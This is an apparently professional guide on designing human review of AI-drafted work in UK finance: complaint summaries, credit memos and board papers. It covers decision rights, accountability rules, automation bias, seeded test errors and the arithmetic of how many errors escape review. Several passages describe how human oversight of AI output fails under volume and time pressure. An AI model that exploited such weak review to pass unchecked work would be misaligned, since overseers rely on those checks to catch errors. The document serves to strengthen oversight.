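
A bank can easily calculate whether handlers have the time it promises them. A ten-minute call produces a transcript of roughly 1,500 words, which takes about six minutes to read. A target of ten complaints an hour gives the handler six minutes per case, so reading one transcript leaves no time for the letter, the account or the decision. The bank would have to lower the target or accept that handlers will work from the summary.

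Finally, the approver must be able to disagree without a penalty. In the German study, staff who feared serious consequences for individual mistakes were likely to be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation. The penalty can be small, such as a long form that appears only when someone rejects the AI draft, or a manager who asks about every rejection and never about an approval. A firm should treat an honest but mistaken rejection the same way as an honest but mistaken approval. It can also ask its approvers when they last rejected a draft and what happened next.

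### Who should not be the only check

The person who prompted the draft has already shaped it. If the relationship manager asks the tool for a memo supporting a £400,000 loan, it will probably write a supportive memo. He may check every figure and still not notice that he never asked about dependence on a single customer. Someone who reads the accounts without the prompt in mind has a better chance of raising that question. The manager should still read the draft, since he knows the business best, but another person needs to compare it with the accounts.

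Pay creates a similar problem. Züger and colleagues point out that a lender's willingness to take risks may depend on whether bonuses reward accurate forecasts or the total volume of credit. They did not measure the effect, but the incentive is clear. A relationship manager who earns commission on completed loans loses money by finding a reason to refuse one. Reading a long transcript takes time that a complaint handler with a bonus for closed cases could spend closing others. The operations director may earn no commission but may have promised the board savings from the outsourcing contract.

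People with an interest in the outcome can take part in the process and even approve routine cases, as long as someone without that interest checks the important ones. A small firm without a separate credit department could have two managers check each other's larger loans, or pay an outside reviewer to examine a selection before completion. The managers' checks provide less protection if both are on the same sales bonus.

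### Absence, delegation and escalation

Each approver needs a named deputy with the same competence, access and limits, so that reviews can continue when the approver is away. If neither is available, the case should wait or move to a more senior approver. The workflow should never approve a case automatically because nobody has responded within a set number of hours. Where a legal deadline applies, as it does to complaints, the firm should arrange cover well before the deadline.

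Handovers need to be obvious to both people. In August 2017 the US destroyer John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues describe how the captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. A notice showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman saw that the wrong one was steering. Similar confusion arises in an office when an approver and a deputy each believe the other is reading a loan file. Assigning the case to one named person at a time prevents this.

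A written delegation should state the type of case, the maximum amount, the end date and whether the deputy can delegate further. An approver who lets the AI tool clear the easy cases changes the process, so the firm should go back to the rating step before allowing this.

Escalation needs a trigger, a recipient and a deadline. The recipient should have more authority or knowledge than the person escalating, and preferably a different incentive. Disagreement between reviewer and approver should be enough to trigger escalation, as should a case that fits none of the usual categories. Staff also need someone to report repeated problems to. If three handlers notice that summaries leave out calls, correcting those three cases is not enough. Züger and colleagues suggest appointing someone to oversee the whole process and keep the people in it informed, and that person could receive such reports.

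### The decision rights for the three cases

The table shows one reasonable way to assign final judgment on the complaint, the loan and the board paper. The amounts and job titles will vary by firm.

| | Complaint rejection | Loan approval | Board paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | A small sum, but possibly serious for this customer | A loss of up to £400,000 and a borrower in trouble | The board accepts a supplier that is not ready |
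| Reversal | Easy if the customer objects, unlikely if she does not | Hard once the bank has paid out | Easy before the board votes, costly after the work moves |
| Timing of review | Before any rejection goes out | Before the bank commits itself | Before the paper goes to the board |
| Reviewer | Complaint handler, using the calls and account notes | Credit analyst who did not prompt the memo | Risk or procurement specialist outside the project who has read the due-diligence report |
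| Approver | The handler, or a second handler if there are signs of hardship | Credit officer or committee | Operations director, after the reviewer has signed |
| Approver's powers | Uphold, reject or investigate further | Approve, change the terms, refuse or return the memo | Submit, amend or withdraw the paper |
| Not enough alone | Anyone paid by the number of cases closed | Relationship manager | The director's project team |
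| Escalation | Team leader, if the handlers disagree or the case is unusual | Next level of credit authority | Chief risk officer, if the director and reviewer disagree |
| Cover for absence | Another handler with the same authority | Credit officer with the same lending limit | An executive with no stake in the project |
| Accountable executive | Executive responsible for complaints | Executive responsible for lending | Executive responsible for operations |

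Under this allocation, the overdraft complaint goes to a second handler because the customer's wages have stopped, even though the AI tool failed to flag her as vulnerable. The board paper gets a reviewer from outside the director's team, because someone who reported to the director would find it awkward to insist on restoring the condition about the supplier's claims system.

### What the accountable executive answers for

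In the UK, naming the accountable executive has legal consequences. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm assigns responsibility for key areas of its business to named individuals, applies for FCA approval for each of them and sets out their duties in a Statement of Responsibilities. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in their areas. The conduct rules also require them to take reasonable steps to delegate to an appropriate person and to oversee the delegated work effectively.

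The executive must be able to explain why the people who decide complaints are suitable and how she would know if they were failing, though she does not have to read individual complaints herself. Signing a monthly report with the line "all decisions reviewed by a human" would be weak evidence of either. It would help if she had approved the list of decisions and its ratings, checked that staffing allowed enough time for review, and acted when results were poor. This is an inference from the general duty, because the regime has no separate list of steps for AI.

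Mills tested the regime against the five levels of his autonomy spectrum. He concludes that it works well when the person is an operator, collaborator or consultant, though at the consultant level the person may have to challenge the AI's output effectively. When the person approves actions the AI has prepared, accountability remains clear but oversight gets harder. At the last level, where the AI acts within set limits and the person observes, the firm still has a named senior manager but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

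A single process can contain several of these levels. In the overdraft case, the handler is an operator when he reads a summary and an approver when he signs a reply the model drafted. If the classifier routes letters and nobody looks at them individually, the bank is only an observer at that step. An executive who hears that complaint handling is "at level one" because staff use summaries may miss the step where her responsibility is hardest to exercise, so she should ask for the level of each decision on the list.

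No firm that responded to the review argued for changing this model of accountability, but respondents wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps. Mills recommends that the FCA provide more clarity as AI becomes more autonomous. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) likewise expects clarification but no change to the regime. A senior manager remains responsible even for a supplier's model whose behaviour is partly outside the firm's control.

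### Should a person decide every serious case?

Those who answer yes can point to circumstances that no system anticipated, like the severance payment. They also argue that people should be able to tell their own story to someone who can act on it, and that customers are owed reasons from a person who has considered them. Crootof and colleagues give MIDAS, a system used by Michigan's unemployment agency, as an example of what can happen otherwise. It accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong.

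The same audit found an error rate of 44% when a person had reviewed the accusation. That is much better, if the two groups of cases were comparable, but reviewers still let through many false accusations. Michigan later agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination, but on these figures, that alone would not have made the system acceptable.

Others would prefer to automate more decisions, test the system thoroughly, sample its results and give customers a proper appeal. Software can treat like cases alike, whereas a loan officer might turn down a joinery company because they remember another joiner who defaulted. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which algorithms made some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, although it also documents systems with high error rates. A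 firm with 20 capable reviewers may also achieve more by giving them 500 difficult cases than by spreading them over 10,000. However, appeals help only customers who realise something is wrong, and sampling leaves most individual errors uncorrected.

Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies also give agencies and vendors a reason to adopt faulty systems and let them blame a junior employee for the errors. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before starting.

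Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, news coverage concentrated on operators who had shut off cooling pumps. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator and relied on a misleading gauge. Managers had also left a recurring pipe problem unresolved for weeks.

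The overdraft case could go the same way. The bank might find that the handler never opened the transcript, record a failure to follow procedure and send him for training, but leave the summary tool and the target of ten cases an hour unchanged. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against this kind of "scapegoating", because the causes of failure are often outside the reviewer's control.

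Many of Green's examples involve predictions, such as whether a defendant should be released before trial, where the official cannot look up the right answer, but a complaint handler can check the call to see what the summary left out. The evidence Green reviewed also predates current language models, though that doesn't show that people review their output any better. Private firms have no direct equivalent of the public approval he proposes. The closest would be a risk committee that is independent of the business unit and can reject a tool.

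The Senior Managers Regime partly addresses Elish's concern, because it names a senior person before anything goes wrong. But it doesn't stop a firm from disciplining the handler first, and the executive could herself become a crumple zone for a supplier whose model she cannot inspect. Crootof and colleagues argue that regulators should govern the whole system of people and machines instead of carelessly placing a person in it, a view most participants in this dispute could probably accept.

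The argument for a person making the final judgment is strong in these three cases because the decisions depend on particular facts, the sources are available to check, and customers or directors may never discover a mistake themselves. But Green is right that before relying on its reviewers, a firm should have evidence that they find errors. If they miss most material errors despite having the time and the sources, the firm should improve the tool or stop using it for that step, rather than add a second signature that would mostly provide another person to blame.

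## Designing a review that finds errors

A reviewer can have the time, the authority and no stake in the outcome and still miss most of the errors. How many get through depends on three numbers:

errors that escape = cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 complaint summaries a month and 4% of them, or 40, contain a material error. Reviewers who catch 60% of these errors miss 16 a month, and reviewers who catch 30% miss 28. These figures are illustrative, and a firm has to estimate its own from its records.

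The formula also helps a firm decide where to spend its effort. If the firm improves the tool so that 2% of drafts are wrong, 14 errors escape even with the weaker reviewers, slightly fewer than the 16 that escape if it doubles the catch rate instead. If the volume doubles to 2,000 drafts and the catch rate falls from 60% to 30% under the strain, 56 errors escape instead of 16. The catch rate is the hardest of the three numbers to predict, because it depends on what the screen shows, what kind of error the draft contains and how many other cases are waiting.

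### Professionals with fair and unfair advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI tool from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first asked 528 members of the public, the "applicants", to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which each received money and chose how much to pay back. Then 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, in online sessions held between June and August 2023. HR staff earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

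One group of 460 chose without help. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

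Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, despite the warning. Those who chose without help tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair model did not remove bias based on nationality.

Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, the tendency to follow it blindly. A manager who looked only at the override rate would have seen plenty of independent judgement. The decisions were still discriminatory because participants did not aim their overrides at the unfair recommendations.

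The payment scheme may partly explain this. Most participants would have earned more by following either model than they did by making their own choices, so those with the unfair model had a financial reason to follow it. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the model.

The models were also simple. They were random forests, which combine many small decision trees, and they rated each person on a handful of facts. Checking a half-page summary is a different job, because the reviewer can look up whether the summary is right. The experiment is good evidence that a warning and the power to override are not enough, but much weaker evidence of how many errors a reviewer would miss in AI-written text.

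### What a banker added to the advice

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with one of Germany's largest savings banks, is closer to ordinary lending. In September 2021, 27 bankers from two branches each assessed ten real personal loans, drawn from a set of 24, as possible investments for customers. They saw seven facts about each loan, rated its risk and recommended whether to invest. They then saw an AI model's risk rating and could change their answers. The researchers withheld the model's recommendation so that the bankers could not simply copy it.

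The bankers moved towards the AI's view, and their final recommendations matched the model's in 70% of cases. On average they were three percentage points less accurate than the model alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few bankers and loans, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The bankers also spent about ten minutes on the whole task, far less than a credit analyst would spend on one business loan.

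In the second stage, the researchers gave customers visiting the branches advice on ten of the loans and analysed the choices of 130 customers. One group received the AI's advice. A second received the advice that bankers had most often given after seeing the AI's rating, and a third received the same advice as the second, with no mention of AI. Customers' final choices matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when the advice came from the AI alone. The effect was strongest for the riskier loans. Leaving out the mention of AI made no significant difference.

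Customers benefited from this because seven of the ten recommendations were right, with or without the banker. But the banker's involvement made people trust the advice more without making it measurably more accurate, and Yang and colleagues warn that such trust could hurt customers where the AI is unreliable. A complaint reply signed by a named handler may have a similar effect. Even if the handler reviewed it poorly, the customer may trust the signature and not object, which could remove the last chance to find the mistake.

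### Errors that reviewers can look up

Firms often try to help reviewers by having the tool provide explanations for its outputs. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in the FCA research note *Credit where credit is due*, tested explanations on 8,860 UK adults, who were consumers rather than bank staff. Each participant chose whether to accept or challenge five invented credit decisions and was paid for every correct answer. Two of the decisions were right. The other three were wrongful rejections, of which one was based on false data, one relied too heavily on a single factor and one ignored the applicant's £280,000 income.

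The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, including data the algorithm had not used. Other groups saw which factors the algorithm had used and how much each one mattered, and one of these groups also saw the exact decision rule. The table shows the share of people who correctly challenged each wrong decision.

| Error | All available data | Factors used, their importance and background data | The same, plus the exact rule |
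|---|---|---|---|
| False data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | 36% | 31% |

People who saw more of the algorithm's logic were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, but their accuracy across all five cases was three to seven percentage points lower. Belton and colleagues suggest that the explanation led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not design the test to find the cause.

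The overdraft complaint fits this pattern closely. The handler checked the fees against the tariff, which catches the kind of error nearly everyone finds, but missed the phone call, the kind that at most half of the participants found. Trained staff might do better than the consumers in the test, but those consumers had more reason to be suspicious than a handler has in ordinary work, because three of the five decisions were wrong and the researchers had warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes.

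Some evidence suggests that professionals are vulnerable too. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their accuracy fell when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. The briefing also cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance, particularly when the task was hard and the explanation simple. A firm should therefore test an explanation on its own staff, using drafts that contain known errors, before adding it to the screen. Asking staff whether they find it helpful would not be enough, as the FCA's participants show.

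### Where attention runs out

Reviewers also spread their attention unevenly. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers that required hiring managers to review the scores and select candidates themselves. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, so employers could rely on solely automated recruitment decisions without realising it.

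In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made them herself and had the information to decide otherwise. She was meaningfully involved in the decisions about green candidates.

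An average catch rate can hide the difference between cases that reviewers study and cases they approve with little checking. Suppose the 1,000 drafts contain 40 errors, ten in the first group and 30 in the second. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the first group and 10% in the second, they miss 28 errors and the overall catch rate is 30%. More training on the cases they already study could save at most one more error. A bank whose tool labels complaints "likely reject" should measure the catch rate for those cases separately, because a wrongly rejected customer is in the same position as a good candidate marked red.

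Volume makes the problem worse, and software companies have run into this early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company under a mandate to double output with AI. The share of proposed code changes that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. Approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept up by letting more changes skip human review. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on other changes, and the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

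The share of changes the company accepted stayed stable, as did the share it later reversed. That is mildly reassuring, but the acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality once the check has become more lenient. A bank whose complaint rejection rate holds steady after it introduces AI summaries should be just as cautious.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend in open-source AI projects, where human review tends to decline as signs of automation increase, but the evidence is mixed. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower than for other changes, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially low review rates, the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before AI agents came into use. Neither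 study is an experiment, and developers can run code to see whether it works, which reviewers can't do with a complaint summary.

### Forming a view before seeing the recommendation

The reviewer can read the source material and record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. In the overdraft case, the handler would read the letter and the contact history, note what the customer was asking for and say whether he was inclined to uphold the complaint. Hiding only the recommendation takes little effort, but it would not have helped him, because the summary had left out the call. Hiding the summary as well gives better protection but uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Five extra minutes a case adds about 83 hours over 1,000 cases.

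The evidence for having reviewers judge before they see the AI's output is reasonable but indirect. TechDispatch reports that some radiology departments encourage clinicians to do this, and that it can reduce automation bias. It also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists of varying experience read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the savings-bank study, bankers made a judgement before and after seeing the AI's rating, but there was no comparison group that saw the rating first, so the study cannot show whether the order helped.

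The method fails if reviewers see the AI output before recording their own view, so the software has to keep the output locked until they have saved one, and it should not accept a view that says only "seems fine". Recording a view first can also make people stubborn. In the savings-bank study, customers whose first choice already matched the advice were much more likely to end up following it, and a reviewer who has committed to an answer may similarly discount a good correction. A firm that does not have time to do this for every case could require a first view for refusals and large loans.

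Two reviewers can use the same principle. If each independently catches 60% of errors, only 6.4 of the 40 errors get past both, compared with 16 for one reviewer. TechDispatch distinguishes between reviewers who work in parallel, without seeing each other's decisions, and those who work in sequence. A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may relax, in which case between 6.4 and 16 errors would get through for twice the labour.

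### Linking each claim to its source

Each statement in a draft can link to the sentence in the transcript or the line in the accounts that supports it. The reviewer then spends less time searching for evidence and more time comparing the draft with it. Most of the work falls on whoever builds the tool, since links to scanned accounts or recorded calls are hard to get right. Reviewers also need permission to open the linked records.

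None of the experiments above tested links. The case for them is an inference from the FCA's results. More than 90% of participants found the error that they could check against the applicant's details, so making more claims checkable should help. The inference is sensible for wrong figures and invented quotations.

Links do not help reviewers find omissions, because a phone call the AI left out has no sentence to link. They can even make omissions easier to miss if a page full of links looks thorough. A link may also lead to a real passage that does not support the claim, so reviewers have to open it and read a few lines on either side of the passage.

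A firm can partly deal with omissions by also listing the source documents that the draft does not use. The overdraft summary would then have come with a note that it did not cite a call transcript from the first month. The FCA test offers some support for this, since people who saw all the available data did best at noticing an ignored factor, though about half of them still missed it. The list has to come directly from the case file, because if the AI tool compiles it, a document missing from the draft may be missing from the list too.

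### Giving reasons for agreeing

If reviewers have to explain only their rejections, agreeing is the quickest way to finish a review. Requiring a reason for agreement too removes that advantage. If the extra writing takes one minute per draft, it adds about 17 hours per 1,000 drafts.

This measure has less evidence behind it than the others, since none of the studies described here tested it. The main argument for it is that reviewers can otherwise agree without having to give a reason, as they did in the growing number of silent approvals at the software company and the glances at red candidates.

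Staff will soon paste "agree with summary" into every case, or ask an AI tool to write the reason for them. This would be harder if handlers had to answer a narrower question, such as which fact in the source decided the case and where they found it, or what the customer's strongest point was and why it failed. A manager also has to read some of the answers, or the firm will have spent 17 hours on text that proves very little.

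### Capping the caseload

To set a daily cap on the number of cases each person reviews, a firm can time several experienced reviewers who open the sources and review each case properly. It can then divide the working day by the time they take per case, leaving room for breaks and difficult cases.

A firm can use its own numbers to calculate whether the cap is worth the money. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 40 errors. A proper review takes 20 minutes per draft and catches 60% of the errors, while a hurried one takes eight minutes and catches 30%. The proper review takes 333 hours in total and the hurried one 133, so the extra 200 hours find 12 more errors, or about one for every 17 hours. These numbers are invented too, but at that rate the cap would clearly be worth the money for errors that could each cost £400,000, and probably not for trivial mistakes in a summary.

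Too little time probably weakens review. TechDispatch cites aviation research suggesting that automation bias can get worse under time pressure. It also describes Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. A bank can't determine from this evidence whether a reviewer should handle 15 complaints a day or 30.

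If a firm limits its reviewers but not the number of drafts, a queue forms, and deadlines put staff under pressure to bypass the reviewers, as happened at the software company. The firm has to decide in advance what to do when drafts arrive faster than people can review them. It can add reviewers, slow the tool down or take some types of case out of the process. Only the accountable executive should be able to let the excess through unreviewed.

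### Using seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed in a test case to see whether reviewers find it. Security staff who screen bags by X-ray work with a similar system called Threat Image Projection. It adds a realistic fake threat to the image at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they found it.

Firms can use seeds to measure what share of planted errors reviewers catch. Ordinary records cannot show a catch rate directly because nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed. Seeds also keep reviewers alert. Someone who reviews 20 drafts a day, 1% of which contain an error, sees about one real error a week, and TechDispatch notes that vigilance declines when failures are rare. It also cites research in which people who had experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. Of the five measures, seeding has the clearest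 precedent in practice, though that precedent comes from reviewing images, not loan files.

Adding 20 test cases to 1,000 real ones increases the review work by only 2%. Writing them takes more effort, because someone who knows the business has to invent mistakes that a good reviewer could find and a careless one would miss. The cases also need to be replaced regularly, because reviewers tell each other about them.

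Wrong dates and amounts are the easiest errors to plant, but a firm that plants only those will overestimate how well its reviewers find errors. At least half the planted errors should probably be omissions, such as a complaint summary that leaves out the crucial call or a credit memo that leaves out the note about a major customer. The firm must also keep test cases separate from live ones so that no customer receives a letter with a planted error. Staff need to know that the firm plants errors and what it does with the results. If missing one leads straight to a disciplinary meeting, reviewers will start hunting for planted errors and query everything that looks slightly odd.

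### When overrides make the outcome worse

The escape formula counts only the errors that reviewers miss, but reviewers can also introduce errors into correct drafts. In the example, 960 of the 1,000 drafts are correct. If reviewers make 2% of those wrong, they add about 19 errors. With a 60% catch rate, the total is then 35, slightly fewer than the 40 that would have gone out with no review. With a 30% catch rate, it is 47, which is worse than no review.

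Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers spoil less than this share of correct drafts:

error rate × catch rate ÷ (1 − error rate)

If 4% of AI outputs contain errors and reviewers catch 60% of those, review adds more errors than it removes once reviewers wrongly change more than 2.5% of the correct outputs. This limit falls as the tool improves, so reviewers who were useful with last year's model may do harm with this year's, even if they work as before.

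Harmful overrides happen. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which doctors, judges and supply chain workers discounted algorithmic advice, possibly getting worse results than the algorithm alone would have. Most of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would also have earned more by following the model, but that could have meant accepting a discriminatory recommendation. A firm therefore has to decide what counts as a better outcome before it can call an override a mistake.

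The risk depends on what the reviewer is changing. If a handler adds a missing phone call to a summary, anyone can check the change against the transcript, and firms should encourage such corrections. If a credit officer overrules a risk score because the applicant "doesn't feel right", nobody can check that judgement against the file, and the officer's own preferences can influence the decision more. Good grounds for an override include a fact the tool did not have, a source that contradicts the draft or a rule that does not fit the case. A reviewer without such grounds can still object, but a colleague should look at the case before the override takes effect.

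The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's work, recommends guidelines on when and how to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data matters most for people who never learn how their cases turned out. A complaint handler can find out within weeks whether the ombudsman reversed her decision, but a credit officer may wait years to learn whether a loan he approved against the tool's advice went bad. He will never learn what happened to a borrower he refused unless the bank checks.

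A firm can overreact to bad overrides. When Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, its advisers had authority to change the result, but TechDispatch reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. A firm should check the quality of overrides without setting a target for their number. It should also weigh errors by the harm they do. Wrongly refunding £180 costs the bank £180, while wrongly rejecting the complaint may leave a customer unable to pay her rent. If reviewers make more wrong refunds but prevent most wrong rejections, the review may be worth keeping even when the total number of errors goes up.

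## Reviewing AI-assisted complaint handling

A complaint reviewer can find most of the facts in letters, call recordings and account records. UK complaint rules specify more fully than data protection law what a firm should do with those facts.

### What the complaint rules ask for

The FCA's *DISP 1 Treating complainants fairly*, the complaints chapter of its rulebook, requires a firm to investigate each complaint "competently, diligently and impartially" and to obtain more information where necessary. The firm must then assess fairly, consistently and promptly what the complaint is about, whether to uphold it and what redress it owes, taking all relevant factors into account. Under the accompanying guidance, these factors may include all the evidence available, similar complaints and the ombudsman's decisions on them. The same standard applies whether a person or a tool gathers the evidence.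 A handler who rejects a complaint based on a summary, without opening the call transcript on file, will struggle to show that the investigation was diligent.

The firm must acknowledge the complaint promptly in writing and normally has eight weeks to send a final response. For complaints about payment services and electronic money, the limit is 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional circumstances. A final response accepts the complaint, offers redress without accepting the complaint, or rejects it with reasons. It must tell the customer that she can now go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the firm needs longer than eight weeks, it has to explain why, and she can go to the ombudsman without waiting for the final response.

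In Australia, the securities regulator ASIC's Regulatory Guide 271 sets a standard limit of 30 calendar days for responding to a complaint, which is shorter than the UK's. It also says that a firm rejecting a complaint should state its findings on the important facts and refer to the information that supports them, whereas the UK rules require only reasons. A UK firm that uses AI drafts could benefit from adopting the Australian practice, because someone would have to open a call recording before the handler could cite it.

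### The work at each stage

| Stage | What AI may do | Likely error | What the reviewer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a complaint | Flag dissatisfaction in calls, chats and letters | Treats a complaint as a query | Original messages that the tool filed as queries |
| Spotting vulnerability | Suggest signs from contacts and transactions | Misses an indirect remark or keeps an old flag | Contact history, including calls before the complaint |
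| Summarising evidence | Build a dated list of events with links | Leaves out a call, or relies on a colleague's note of it | The complaint, the full document list and the key calls |
| Finding the cause | Group similar cases and suggest causes | Stops at the last event before the loss | Earlier records and similar complaints |
| Deciding | Retrieve rules and ombudsman decisions | Repeats the firm's old mistakes or applies a later rule | The rule or decision itself, with its date |
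| Calculating redress | Do the arithmetic with an approved formula | Uses the wrong start date or interest rate, or omits a loss | Account statements and the current formula |
| Writing the letter | Draft from the reviewer's reasons | Answers an easier complaint than the customer made | The customer's own words, next to the draft |

### Decisions that look clerical

If a complaint is missed at the first stage, no later reviewer sees it. Under the FCA's definition, a complaint can be spoken or written and need not be justified. Customers rarely say that they are making one. Someone who types "Why have you charged me again when your colleague said this would stop?" has asked a question and made a complaint. If a chatbot explains the charge and files the message as a query, the bank sends no acknowledgement or final response and doesn't tell the customer about the ombudsman.

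Even an accurate tool can lose many complaints this way. Suppose a bank receives 20,000 messages a month and its tool correctly sends 1,000 of them to the complaints team. If 1% of the other 19,000 are also complaints, the tool has missed 190, or 16% of the total, although it has classified about 99% of all messages correctly. The complaints team never sees the missed complaints, so someone has to read a sample of the messages filed as queries. A sample of 300 would turn up about three missed complaints, enough to show a problem but too few to measure it precisely. The bank should also set the tool to pass doubtful messages to a person, since a query sent to the complaints team by mistake wastes only a few minutes.

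If a firm resolves a complaint by the end of the third business day after receiving it, the usual time limits do not apply and the firm can send a shorter letter, which must still mention the ombudsman. The firm must still investigate, and the complaint counts as resolved only when the customer has indicated that she accepts the response. A tool may classify "ok thanks" as acceptance when she meant only that she had read the message, or close the chat because she stopped replying. The reviewer needs to read her last few messages before the firm treats the complaint as resolved.

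Other labels can decide what happens to a case. If a tool misses that a complaint concerns a payment service, it may set a response deadline of eight weeks instead of 15 business days. A firm may reject a complaint that is too old for the ombudsman without considering its merits, so a wrong date can end the case. A firm may also forward a complaint to another firm that it reasonably believes is responsible. A person should check the original documents before any of these labels takes effect.

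The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) also raised concerns about triage in its evidence to the Mills Review. It said that firms increasingly use AI to route cases and analyse customers' mood. It accepted that this can speed up replies but warned that rigid or opaque algorithms could filter out complex or unusual vulnerabilities. It asked the FCA for guidance that firms should show that their triage finds and supports vulnerable customers. It also wanted customers to know that they can ask for human review and a plain explanation when AI has influenced an outcome, and it wanted firms to explain to the ombudsman how AI contributed.

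The ombudsman was warning of a risk and did not say how many customers triage had failed. A firm would learn more by sampling its own queries than by waiting for complaints about the tool, since customers often cannot tell that it was used.

### From the evidence to the letter

An accurate summary can still lead the handler to the wrong rule. Suppose it says that a customer went overdrawn on her "current account", and the handler compares the fees with the standard tariff. If she has a basic bank account, the bank must not charge any fees or interest on an unarranged overdraft, according to the list of products in the FCA's *Improving the Complaints Reporting process* (2025). The handler therefore needs to check the account record as well as the statement.

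AI can help find causes because it can compare thousands of complaints and detect that many began after the same system change. Firms have a duty to look for such patterns and correct the root causes where reasonable. In a single case, though, the tool is likely to name the event closest to the loss, such as a failed payment. The reviewer has to ask why the payment failed and whether the firm could have prevented it.

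A tool that retrieves the firm's own past cases will reproduce the firm's habits in deciding complaints. If handlers wrongly rejected a type of complaint for two years, those rejections will look like a consistent policy. Ombudsman decisions are a better guide, provided the reviewer opens them and checks that they exist. Under existing guidance, firms should already relay ombudsman decisions to the staff who handled the complaint. Where AI drafted the rejection, firms should also send the ombudsman's decision to whoever maintains the tool.

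The reviewer also has to check which year's standards the tool applied. According to Mondaq's *Financial Ombudsman Service Outlines Next Phase Of Service Reforms*, the ombudsman is changing its rules to make clearer that it judges firms by the standards in force at the time of the event. A tool that retrieves today's guidance for a loan made in 2019 could wrongly uphold or reject a complaint.

In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026), the ombudsman's chief operating officer, writes that the ombudsman will never use AI to replace its experts' judgement. This policy does not bind firms, but if a customer takes a rejected complaint to the ombudsman, a person will decide the case on the evidence and may overturn a rejection that relied on an incomplete summary.

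Software calculates redress well once someone has chosen the right inputs. Mondaq reports that the ombudsman has recently changed the interest rate on some of its awards, so a tool that copies the method from old letters may use an outdated rate. Refunding a charge may also not be enough. The reviewer should consider what position the customer would have been in without the mistake, taking account of interest, effects on her credit file and any distress.

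The handler can first write the decision and two or three reasons for it, then have the tool draft the letter from them. If the tool also supplies the reasons, the letter may give reasons that nobody used to make the decision. The compulsory wording about the ombudsman should come from a fixed template. The handler then checks that the letter answers each point in the customer's complaint.

### When the customer also used AI

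Customers now use AI too, which adds to the reviewer's work. The Financial Ombudsman Service estimated from an early analysis of a small sample that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments, the first view a caseworker gives of a complaint. AI made some of these responses clearer, and it can help people who struggle to write or face a language barrier. Other responses cited laws or ombudsman decisions that did not exist, and caseworkers had to spend time checking them. Some professional representatives sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages.

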